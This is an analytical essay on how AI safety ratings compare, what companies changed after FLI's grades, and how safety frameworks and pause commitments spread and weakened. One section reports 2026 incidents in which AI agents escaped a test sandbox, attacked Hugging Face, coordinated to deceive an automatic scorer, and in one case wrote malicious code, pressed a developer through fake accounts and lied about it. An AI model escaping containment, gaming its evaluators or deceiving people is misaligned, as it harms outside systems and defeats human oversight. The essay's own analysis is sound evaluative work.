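Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two such lists agree. It is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The formula is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of companies and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. SaferAI and FLI differ by two places on Meta and by one each on Google DeepMind and xAI, so S is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. With five companies, the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The same formula gives AI Lab Watch a correlation of 0.8 with FLI and 0.7 with SaferAI.

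Five companies are too few for these figures to prove much, even though they sound high. There are 120 ways to order five companies, and 14 of them would agree with SaferAI's order at least as well as FLI's did. Two raters who ranked the companies at random would therefore reach a correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12 percent of the time. Small differences in scores can also change the correlation a lot. FLI put xAI ahead of Meta by only 0.17 points on its four-point scale, and if those two had swapped places, the correlation with SaferAI would have been 0.9.

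The raters also share much of their evidence, since FLI uses SaferAI's indicators to judge the same safety frameworks. If a company's framework describes better practices than the company follows, both raters will probably overrate the company, and their agreement will make the mistaken ratings look confirmed. Model tests can also affect the other ratings, because developers report some of Gray Swan's results in their system cards, and FLI's reviewers may take this as evidence of careful testing.

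Disagreements between raters are easier to understand when the raters use different evidence. OpenAI ranked near the top with FLI and SaferAI but fell towards the bottom of the Stanford transparency index, most of which has little to do with catastrophic risk. A grade that combined these ratings would be hard to interpret, and investors have the same problem with corporate sustainability ratings.

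Agreement between document scores and attacks on actual models is more informative, because publishing a policy doesn't make a model harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, some in Google DeepMind's and the most in xAI's. SaferAI and FLI both rank the four companies in an order consistent with these results. Only 2 of the 24 possible orders are consistent with them, so a random ranking would match about 8 percent of the time. This is modest evidence that companies with better documents also build better safeguards against misuse, though they may simply have more money and staff for both.

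Gray Swan's reward-hacking results also fit FLI's 2026 grades fairly well, but the fit depends on which models we compare. For Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Z.ai and xAI, the rank correlation is 0.9 using each company's best reported model. It falls to 0.6 using each company's worst, because Gemini 3.8 Flash drops Google DeepMind to last place. Buyers therefore can't use a company's grade to decide which of its models to trust.

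### The 2026 break-ins as a check

Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest grades in every edition of FLI's index since 2025, but in the summer of 2026 both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. If a good rating means that a company is careful, highly rated companies should have fewer serious incidents, and these cases seem to show the opposite. The latest grades couldn't take them into account because FLI finished collecting evidence on 3 June, before the disclosures.

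In July, during a hacking test called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the most capable model involved wasn't yet public, and the public versions have stronger safeguards.

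Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, recounts in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that OpenAI's case prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* reports that Anthropic found three occasions when a Claude model had started hacking outside systems during an evaluation.

AISI then reported incidents in its own tests of both companies' models. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos wrote malicious code and used fake accounts to urge a human developer to add it to a project. It then told people this was an innocent mistake, according to Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans*. AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet, hadn't told them to stay off it and had switched off the safeguards against hacking, as Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking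 during testing* (2026). AISI's researchers weren't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

All these incidents happened during tests. A company that never tested its agents' hacking abilities would have avoided them without being any safer. A weaker model might also have tried to escape and failed. The number of incidents we hear about depends on how many risky runs a company does, how often its agents break out, how many of those cases its staff notice, and how many they disclose.

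A simple count of disclosed incidents can mislead, as an invented example shows. Company A carries out 100,000 risky runs, and its agents break out in 1 of every 20,000. It finds and discloses four of the five incidents. Company B carries out 10,000 runs, and its agents break out in 1 of every 2,000. It also has five incidents, but it reads few of its logs, finds only one and doesn't disclose it. The public count is four incidents for A and none for B, although B's agents are ten times as likely to break out per run.

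Counting complaints from users has a similar flaw. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, collected from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI model sorted them into categories. A popular coding agent will also attract more complaints than a rarely used one.

The incidents still count against the companies. OpenAI was responsible for keeping its agents in a closed environment, and it failed. The incidents also reveal a gap in the ratings, since a company can publish a detailed framework and build a model that resists jailbreaks but still run its own experiments carelessly. Four months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 percent on Gray Swan's tasks, which may mean OpenAI fixed much of the problem. But those ordinary tasks are very different from a hacking test with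 1,200 agents, so the score is weak evidence that the same thing couldn't happen again.

How a rater treats one incident also affects whether companies report the next. Mowshowitz argues that companies should end up better off for sharing more, but deserve no credit for disclosures that others force on them. OpenAI confirmed its part in the attack five days after Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, whereas Anthropic found its cases by searching its records. A rater could take points off both companies for poor containment and give Anthropic some back for the search. To compare their failure rates, it would need to know how many runs each company did and how many it checked. Anthropic plans to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review its incidents from the inside, which could produce some of those numbers.

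## Which practices changed after the grades, and which promises were kept

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives companies recommendations along with their grades. Its December 2025 edition told eight companies what to improve. The evidence it collected for the next edition, up to 3 June 2026, shows what they had done about it six months later. Some requests are easy to check, because a company either did what the Future of Life Institute asked or didn't:

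| Request in December 2025 | Companies asked | Had done it by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer FLI's survey | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Meta |
| Sign the European Union's code of practice, or consider it | Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None |
| Publish a safety framework | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None |
| Publish a whistleblowing policy | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None |
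| Start paying outsiders who find flaws | DeepSeek | None |

Companies met one of these 14 requests, by filling in a questionnaire. xAI didn't respond in 2026, which the Future of Life Institute describes as the company's first failure to do so since the first edition.

Twelve of the 14 requests went to Chinese companies, which may have reasons for ignoring them that have little to do with safety. FLI suggests that these companies make few voluntary commitments partly because their government steers them through regulation, including drafts that aren't yet law. It also cites a 2025 report that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to deal with the media without approval. A company in that position may give little weight to a survey from an American campaign group.

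### The larger recommendations

The other recommendations are harder to judge, and separating three kinds of change helps. Disclosure gives outsiders information about the company. A change of procedure alters how its staff work. A costly limit on action stops the company from doing something profitable, such as releasing a model. The requests and criticisms below date from December 2025, and the second column describes the position in June 2026 unless it gives another date.

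| FLI's request or criticism | What followed | Kind of change | Link the company stated | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblowing policy | It published the policy | Disclosure | The earlier promise, but no mention of its grade | A new California law |
| Meta should protect whistleblowers more openly | It told FLI that it was writing new rules, but its main policy was still private | Disclosure, with a procedure to follow | None cited by FLI | The same law |
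| Meta should strengthen outside evaluation | Several outside groups tested its Muse Spark model | Procedure | None cited by FLI | New leadership, pressure to match rivals |
| Anthropic had skipped human uplift trials | It ran trials for one model and none for a later one | Procedure, not sustained | None cited by FLI | It may have planned the trials already |
| Anthropic should use independent, uncensored evaluators | It could still review and redact what they published | None clear | – | – |
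| Google DeepMind should stop choosing and paying its evaluators | It still paid them | None | – | – |
| OpenAI should open itself to independent audit | FLI found no independent review of its safety evaluations | None | – | – |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should set measurable danger thresholds | FLI asked all three again in July 2026 | None sufficient | – | – |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind should lobby less against state safety laws | FLI's reviewers still found them hostile to such laws | None | – | – |

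None of these changes puts a costly limit on what a company can do. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic accepted such a limit in early 2026, when it gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. But the December edition had no indicator on military use, so Anthropic wasn't responding to a recommendation. In June, the US Commerce Department imposed another costly limit when it ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release.

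SaferAI's checklist also asks for measurable thresholds, so two raters wanted much the same thing, and the leading companies still hadn't provided it. G42 took SaferAI's advice on its framework, but that doesn't show that G42 sought the advice because it was competing for a better score.

### Whistleblowing policies

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy comes closest to a change made for the index. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) recorded the company's promise in December, and the policy was public by June. Expecting the same question in every edition gives a company some reason to improve its answer. But California's SB 53 explains the timing at least as well. The law took effect in January 2026, protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires an anonymous reporting channel. OpenAI's policy is weaker evidence of FLI's influence, because FLI links to a copy dated October 2024,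 two months before its first grades.

Meta's survey answer is clearer evidence of the law's influence. The company said it was writing rules for reporting breaches of its safety framework and any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses nearly identical wording. Meta may have welcomed the chance to tell FLI about the rules, but its lawyers probably based them on the statute.

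FLI scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 features. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and none of the other five companies averaged above 1. Google had not published its policy, but FLI scored the description Google gave in the survey.

The companies' scores differ more on individual items than on average. OpenAI got full marks for confirming receipt of a report within seven days and for updating the employee on progress within three months. Anthropic got zero for both, although SB 53 requires monthly updates for employees who use the anonymous channel. Anthropic may send these updates, but its published policy earned no credit for them. No company promises to check for retaliation during the year after an investigation.

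A policy also has to work in a real dispute. An arbitrator has barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and she faces fines of $50,000 per breach. Employees deciding whether to report a dangerous model will know about her case, even though it isn't about AI safety. Meta scored zero on whether it states that non-disparagement agreements can't be used to silence people with safety concerns.

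### Outside testers and independent reviewers

Meta made the most convincing change of procedure. The December edition recommended that it make its internal and external evaluation more robust. For Muse Spark, Meta brought in Apollo Research to look for deceptive behaviour, Irregular to test hacking ability, and SecureBio and others to help with biological risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, the testers finished before Meta began using the model widely inside the company. In this respect Meta was more careful than OpenAI, which received a much higher grade but began broad internal use before its outside testers had finished.

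New leadership explains Meta's change better than the law does. FLI's reviewers noticed a shift in Meta's attitude to severe risks after a reshuffle in 2025. SB 53 requires a large developer to say how far outsiders were involved in assessing a model, but a developer could comply by saying they weren't involved. The EU's code of practice expects outside evaluation in most cases, but Meta refused to sign it. Meta may also have wanted to match what OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did, which would be a small example of a race to the top. The rating could have contributed in either case, but nothing in FLI's account isolates its effect.

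The other leading companies still largely controlled the outside testing of their models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave testers at most three weeks of continuous access. Google DeepMind said it checks its testers' independence and that their pay doesn't depend on their conclusions, but it writes the published summary and has the final say over it. OpenAI usually requires testers to get approval before publishing findings from pre-release testing. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute an early version of Claude Opus 4.7, but could review and redact what the institute published.

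In December the Future of Life Institute (FLI) praised Z.ai for allowing outside evaluators to publish their results without censorship. In its next survey response, Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing GLM-5, the model FLI examined. The promise of free publication therefore had no effect before that model's release.

Independent review goes further than outside testing because the reviewer checks whether the company's own experiments were sound and whether it interpreted the results fairly. FLI found no such review for any of the nine models it examined in 2026. Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they complied with their legal duties. Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy around the time a law came into force, whereas the legal deadline for independent review was still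 far away when FLI found none. Legislatures may therefore have affected the timing more than FLI did, but one company's policy is weak evidence.

### Human uplift trials

Anthropic's record on human uplift trials shows how easily a before-and-after comparison can mislead. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute criticised the company for running no such trial in its latest round of risk assessment. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic ran two. One measured whether AI could serve as a creative expert in biology, and the other asked specialists with doctorates to plan a difficult piece of virology with the model's help. From these facts alone, an observer could have credited the index with the change.

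However, Anthropic ran no uplift trial for Claude Opus 4.7. It relied instead on expert red-teamers (people who try to make a model do harm), long tasks and automated tests. Anthropic could argue that a model much like the previous one didn't need another expensive experiment, and that it had already judged Opus 4.7 to require strong safeguards. Preparation for the two trials probably began before FLI's criticism appeared, since the release came so soon after the grades.

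The other companies did less. OpenAI has mentioned no randomised trial in its system cards since GPT-5. One laboratory trial, which included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested whether AI helped novices more than the internet alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, coordinated the trial and paid part of the cost. Competition gives a company little reason to pay for an experiment that could show its product is dangerous, and sharing the cost and any bad results with rivals may work better.

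### Late, missing and thin system cards

xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card, despite its promise to share test results, is the clearest lapse among the rated companies. It did produce a card for Grok 4.1, dated 17 November 2025. The card compares the model with others on biology, chemistry and hacking tests, and reports that it scored worse than its predecessor on deception and manipulation. But the Future of Life Institute found that it gave no overall risk level, said nothing about outside testing and left out any test of whether the model could automate AI research. xAI corrected the missing document more thoroughly than the missing safety work.

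xAI published the card before FLI gave its December advice, so FLI can't take credit for it on that basis. FLI also asked xAI to allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4. The next edition still examined Grok 4.1, so its evidence couldn't show whether xAI followed that advice with a later model.

FLI also asked DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in December to publish system cards and basic evaluations. It later found no published assessment of biological, chemical or cyber risk for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Z.ai reported a hacking score for GLM-5 as a measure of capability but did not assess the risk.

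A company can publish a model card on time and still leave readers unsure what it tested. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety evaluations, though it described the changes, and its model card referred readers to a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro for details of the tests. State laws now require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. These laws should make missing documents rarer, but they can't guarantee that the tests are any good.

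### Why the comparison is weak

Few companies train frontier models, and FLI has graded nearly all of them, so there is no similar unrated group to show what would have happened without the index. Even with such a group, a large difference in adoption could be due to chance because there are so few companies. Suppose five of eight rated companies adopted a practice in a year, compared with two of eight similar unrated ones. If the seven adopters were scattered at random among the 16 companies, at least five would fall in the rated group about 16 percent of the time.

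FLI has also changed its indicators, its panel and the models it examines, and new laws arrived in the same months as the grades. Its choice of recommendations is a further problem, because a rater that asks for something companies are already preparing will seem influential even if it has no effect, while one that asks only for what they have always refused may seem powerless.

The evidence that grades change practices would be stronger if, soon after a bad grade, a company changed something that FLI measures and no law requires, while companies outside the index did not. Internal emails or former employees could confirm that managers had the grade in mind. It would also help to know whether companies drop a practice after FLI stops measuring it. FLI has removed an indicator on carbon offsets, for example, so a researcher could check whether companies then disclosed less about them.

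Mistral is another test case because it entered the index only in July 2026. It had promised a safety framework but had not published one two years later. If it publishes one soon after receiving its F, the grade would be a plausible cause, though the timing would be weaker evidence if a European deadline fell in the same month.

### Promises to the White House

Governments have collected promises from many more companies than FLI has graded. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

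The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the White House's own words. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three questions about cybersecurity, insider threats and restricted access. A company got a point if its public documents showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

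| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 43.3% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

The average was 53.3 percent. The paper's text gives Adobe 36.7 percent, but its averages and the order of its list only make sense if Adobe scored 50 percent.

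Results varied even more between commitments. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, about 53 percent on sharing information, 34.4 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and 17 percent on protecting model weights. The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent for weights, but the average can't exceed 20.8 percent, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 66.7.

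The high score for labelling is misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks, but eight of them make no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Those eight each received four points, as many as Apple earned on the whole test.

Companies did best where a promise matched their commercial interests. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every type of risk the White House listed, and only those two had agreements giving the government's AI safety institute access to their models. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect insider threats.

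The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4 percent against 40.7 percent for the others. The Forum publishes guidance on safety practices, so membership may have helped. But its members are also the large developers with the most staff to write documents, and several helped found it because they already cared about safety. The first seven signatories also scored higher than the eight that joined two months later, 69.0 percent to 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues think the promises probably fitted the first group's existing business better.

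### What those scores leave out

A zero in the study doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require publication, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. A point doesn't prove much either, since Meta got one for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The White House had promised the public "safety, security, and trust" in language so vague that the researchers often had to decide what would count.

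Wang and colleagues report that their two scorers agreed 75.6 percent of the time, and they call this agreement substantial. But with an average pass rate near one half, two people guessing independently would agree about 50 percent of the time. Small differences between companies therefore deserve little weight.

The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because it has no scores from before 2023 and it gave companies points for things they might have done anyway. It recommends that future commitments specify what counts as success and require a public report six months later.

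The study is useful for testing FLI's influence because its evidence ends in December 2024, the month of FLI's first grades. Another team could apply the same rubric again and compare how scores changed at the four companies FLI has graded since then (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and at the other 12. The comparison would be imperfect because the four started with an average of 77 percent, compared with 46 percent for the rest, so they had much less room to improve.

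### Promises made in Seoul

The commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check, because each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest edition, all but DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud signed. Two years later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but Z.ai and Mistral hadn't.

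Whether a company follows its framework is harder to check than whether it published one. FLI lists Anthropic and Meta as having mostly implemented their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. At least part of this information comes from the companies' own answers, so a company with a modest framework may report more progress than one that promised a lot. All five also reserved the right to rewrite their frameworks, and several have since weakened their promises to pause.

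### What the companies told legislators

Lobbying affects whether one company's good practice becomes a rule for every company. Outsiders can also compare what company leaders say publicly about safety with how the companies respond to bills. FLI's account covers California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 better than New York's RAISE Act, for which it records no position from Anthropic.

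| Company | What its leaders have said | How it responded to legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25 percent | Objected to parts of SB 1047, then gave it cautious support; endorsed SB 53 and SB 315 |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman asked the US Senate for licensing and outside audits in 2023 | Opposed SB 53 and changed course on Illinois's legislation within a month |
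| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis wants AI risk treated as seriously as climate change | Google was "largely uncooperative on policy", in one reviewer's words |
| xAI | Elon Musk told a jury that AI "could kill us all" | Said little about most bills, though Musk personally backed SB 1047 |
| Meta | Alexandr Wang, now its chief AI officer, has called superintelligence a matter of national security | FLI's reviewers saw an adversarial stance towards safety regulation |

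Money has gone to both sides of the debate over AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports safeguards and plans to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helped found Leading the Future, a political group that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) says has raised more than $125 million. FLI's reviewers counted Brockman's involvement against OpenAI, although a founder's political project isn't the same as company policy.

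A company can oppose a safety bill without being careless, because the bill may be badly written. Even Anthropic wanted changes to SB 1047. Anthropic also called federal rules better than a patchwork of state laws, but opposed federal attempts to block those laws. These positions are consistent, since a company can prefer one national standard and still want state rules until Congress passes it.

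OpenAI's statements on regulation are harder to reconcile. In 2023 Altman urged senators to require licences, and in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. A legislator who relied on his earlier testimony would have expected more help from OpenAI with SB 53, which requires much less than a licence, though Altman may have changed his mind about the best policy. FLI's December recommendation seems to have had little effect, because in July FLI again told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their statements on safety.

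### Which findings count as safety-washing

Z.ai's Seoul promise fits the definition of safety-washing, a reputation for safety that doesn't reflect lower risk. The company signed but published no framework, and it still benefited in 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies without frameworks got a small increase in their scores that year for signing safety commitments. Mistral broke the same promise and got an F for its framework, so any reputation it gained came from signing.

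xAI's legal status fits too. The company gave up its status as a benefit corporation but was still claiming it in court in May 2025. The change hadn't yet become public, so people could go on believing that xAI had a duty to the public that it had dropped.

The index has also rewarded companies for statements that required little of them. FLI lists OpenAI's call for global institutions that could slow AI development among the company's signs of progress. In the same edition, FLI objects that OpenAI and Anthropic would pause only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped too, and that neither explained what would trigger a pause. FLI also credits Meta with paying outsiders to find flaws linked to catastrophic risk, but the programme described in FLI's grading sheet covers only privacy and security. If these entries improve readers' opinion of OpenAI or Meta, FLI has contributed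 to safety-washing.

In most of the other failures, the company did part of what it had promised. Anthropic ran uplift trials and then skipped one. After two embarrassing incidents in 2025, xAI published Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that shape its answers. It promised to keep them up to date, but FLI found no update after December. Meta had not yet finished its whistleblowing rules or released the public description it had promised of how its models should behave.

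At most, the low White House scores show partial compliance, because the researchers couldn't distinguish a broken promise from one kept in secret. I would treat the lobbying separately. Google and OpenAI may have gained goodwill from their leaders' warnings about AI, and the companies' resistance to state laws is a good reason to discount those warnings. But that resistance doesn't show that their models are less safe than the companies claim.

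## How safety policies spread from company to company, and how they were weakened

Safety frameworks are the best-documented case of one AI company's practice appearing at others. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven more companies had published their own by the end of 2025. Several of these companies then loosened their promises to pause, so the same history can be used to test both the race to the top and the race to the bottom.

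### From one policy to twelve

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | The White House announces the first voluntary commitments from AI companies |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework in a trial version |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and 16 companies promise frameworks at a summit in Seoul |
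| February 2025 | Meta and xAI publish frameworks |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a competitor clause |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a competitor clause, and California enacts SB 53 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unconditional pause commitment |

The three earliest frameworks have different names for much the same if-then rule. Anthropic used the term Capability Thresholds for abilities that call for stronger protection, and Required Safeguards for the protections that go with each threshold. Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI sorted dangers into four levels and later kept two, High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical.

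The idea came from METR, which grew out of Christiano's research group. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. Four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments by then, so eight of the 20 signatories still had no published framework.

These dates allow a rough version of Dubach's test, which compares the spread of safety practices with the spread of capabilities. OpenAI's policy came three months after Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's came eight months after, and Meta's and xAI's came 17 months after. Dario Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart in capability, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. By that measure, OpenAI kept up on safety policy but Meta and xAI did not, even though writing a policy is much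 easier than building a competitive model.

### What the companies copied

METR looked for nine elements in each framework:

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on the released model | 12 | – |
| Oversight of the policy | 12 | – |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | – |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
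| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| A timetable for tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42) have all nine elements. Amazon lacks only the conditions for halting development, the element that could cost it the most. Cohere has four, and its framework deals mostly with everyday harms such as insecure code.

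The elements that all twelve companies adopted leave them a lot of freedom. A company can promise oversight and regular updates without giving up any product, and the promise to update also lets it rewrite the rest of its policy. METR counted which elements were present but did not measure how strong they were. SaferAI gave no company more than half marks for its promise to pause.

Some of the policies' wording is too close to be a coincidence. Anthropic set one of its weapons thresholds at helping people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI set one at helping anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". For their highest risk level, OpenAI and Microsoft both describe a model that helps an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat". Microsoft was OpenAI's largest partner, which may explain that resemblance better than competition does.

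The companies didn't converge on everything. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the subject through other policies. Five months later, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation.

### Imitation, governments and shared advisers

Anthropic wanted others to copy its policy and still lists "exportable" among the qualities it looks for in risk governance. But even the first framework appeared under government pressure, two months after the White House commitments, which covered security testing and information sharing. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* found it unclear whether companies had done such work only because of the pledge. The commitments had no danger thresholds or conditions for a pause, so the frameworks' central idea can't have come from the White House.

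Imitation reasonably explains why OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies, since they did so before any company had signed the Seoul commitments. Shared advisers explain it nearly as well. Anthropic's founders and Christiano had all worked at OpenAI, and METR had tested models for both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the same few people recommend a policy to two developers, the second may adopt it without caring much what the first did. The industry has since formalized this influence through the Frontier Model Forum, whose guidance describes a standard process of testing a model's abilities and then its safeguards, with outsiders checking the work.

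The timing suggests that government pressure influenced the later adopters more than imitation did. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs that month, after more than a year in which Anthropic's example had not led them to do so. Among the companies FLI grades, five of the seven signatories have published frameworks, and neither of the two non-signatories has. This comparison covers few companies, and those already planning a framework would have been readier to sign. Still, if companies adopted frameworks only by imitating each other, Meta should have published earlier.

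### From policy to law

Four sets of rules now turn parts of these frameworks into duties or expectations:

| Rule | What it adds |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it |
| European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025 | Developers that sign must define measurable levels of risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A large developer must write and publish a safety framework |
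| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | An outside auditor must check every year whether a large developer met its legal duties |

METR prints passages from SB 53 and the European code beside the company policies, and the similarities are clear. SB 53 requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The European code is stricter because it requires signatories to include at least one risk level that the model hasn't reached yet.

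Neither rule limits how dangerous a model may become, so the company still sets that limit, which is the most important one. It can also choose which document the law covers. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. California may therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary.

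The laws also arrived late. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause commitment only a month after SB 53 took effect. A law that requires companies to keep their own safety commitments can lead more companies to make them, but it can't stop a company from replacing its commitments with weaker ones.

### How the promises to pause changed

OpenAI (2023) called its first framework "a living document", which was fair warning that it would change.

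| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From December 2023, no further development of a model whose risk stays at the top level despite safeguards | From April 2025, "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | No competitor clause in version 2.0 | Version 3.0 lets it relax safeguards if rivals don't apply similar ones |
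| Meta | "We will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk | By July 2026, FLI's panel counted Meta among the companies that had weakened or dropped pause commitments |
| Anthropic | From September 2023, a pause in training more powerful models if its safety procedures fall behind | From February 2026, no such promise when it believes it has no lead over competitors |

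OpenAI attached four conditions to its clause. It would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. The public announcement is the most useful condition, because outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had used the clause.

Suppose three developers have safeguards of strength 80, 80 and 40, and the two stronger ones adopt OpenAI's clause. If the third releases a dangerous model, the others may lower their safeguards to just above 40, so the least careful company sets the lower limit for the rest. The clause's condition about overall risk ought to prevent so large a drop, but each developer would judge for itself whether it met that condition.

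Anthropic's revision went furthest. In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One safeguard it moved into the second group was RAND Security Level 4, a standard of protection against theft by very capable hackers. GovAI's researchers had an initial reaction that was "rather negative", but they pointed out that Anthropic wasn't lowering any safeguard already in place.

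Anthropic also began publishing Risk Reports that assess its overall risk, with provision for outside review, and a list of nonbinding safety goals. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists commitments about competitors, including a promise to match a rival's more effective safeguard if Anthropic could do so at similar cost. This makes the race to the top a rule, but the limit on cost excludes more expensive safeguards, which companies are least likely to copy unless a rule requires it.

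According to Axios, reviewers on FLI's panel accused all four companies of "moving the goalposts" just as their models were becoming more powerful.

### A race to the bottom, or promises nobody could keep?

Fourteen months before Anthropic's revision, Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended early frameworks as first attempts that companies should try out and improve. He argued that waiting for solid research could take decades. He suggested that critics worry less about a lack of rigour and look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions those frameworks leave open.

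Anthropic does well on how often it revises its safety policy, with five versions in 29 months. But Karnofsky had in mind improvements such as replacing a test that a company has learned is too weak. Removing the consequence of failing the test is harder to describe as learning, although Anthropic did learn that most of its rivals weren't going to bind themselves in the same way.

Murgia reports in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that Anthropic cited pressure from competitors and a lack of faith in one-sided pledges when it changed its policy. Three days after the new version took effect, a dispute with the Pentagon showed how strong that pressure could be. The Trump administration cut ties with Anthropic over its limits on military use. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal within hours, and Google followed. OpenAI claimed to have negotiated its own safeguards,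 but Anthropic had still lost business to its rivals because of its limits.

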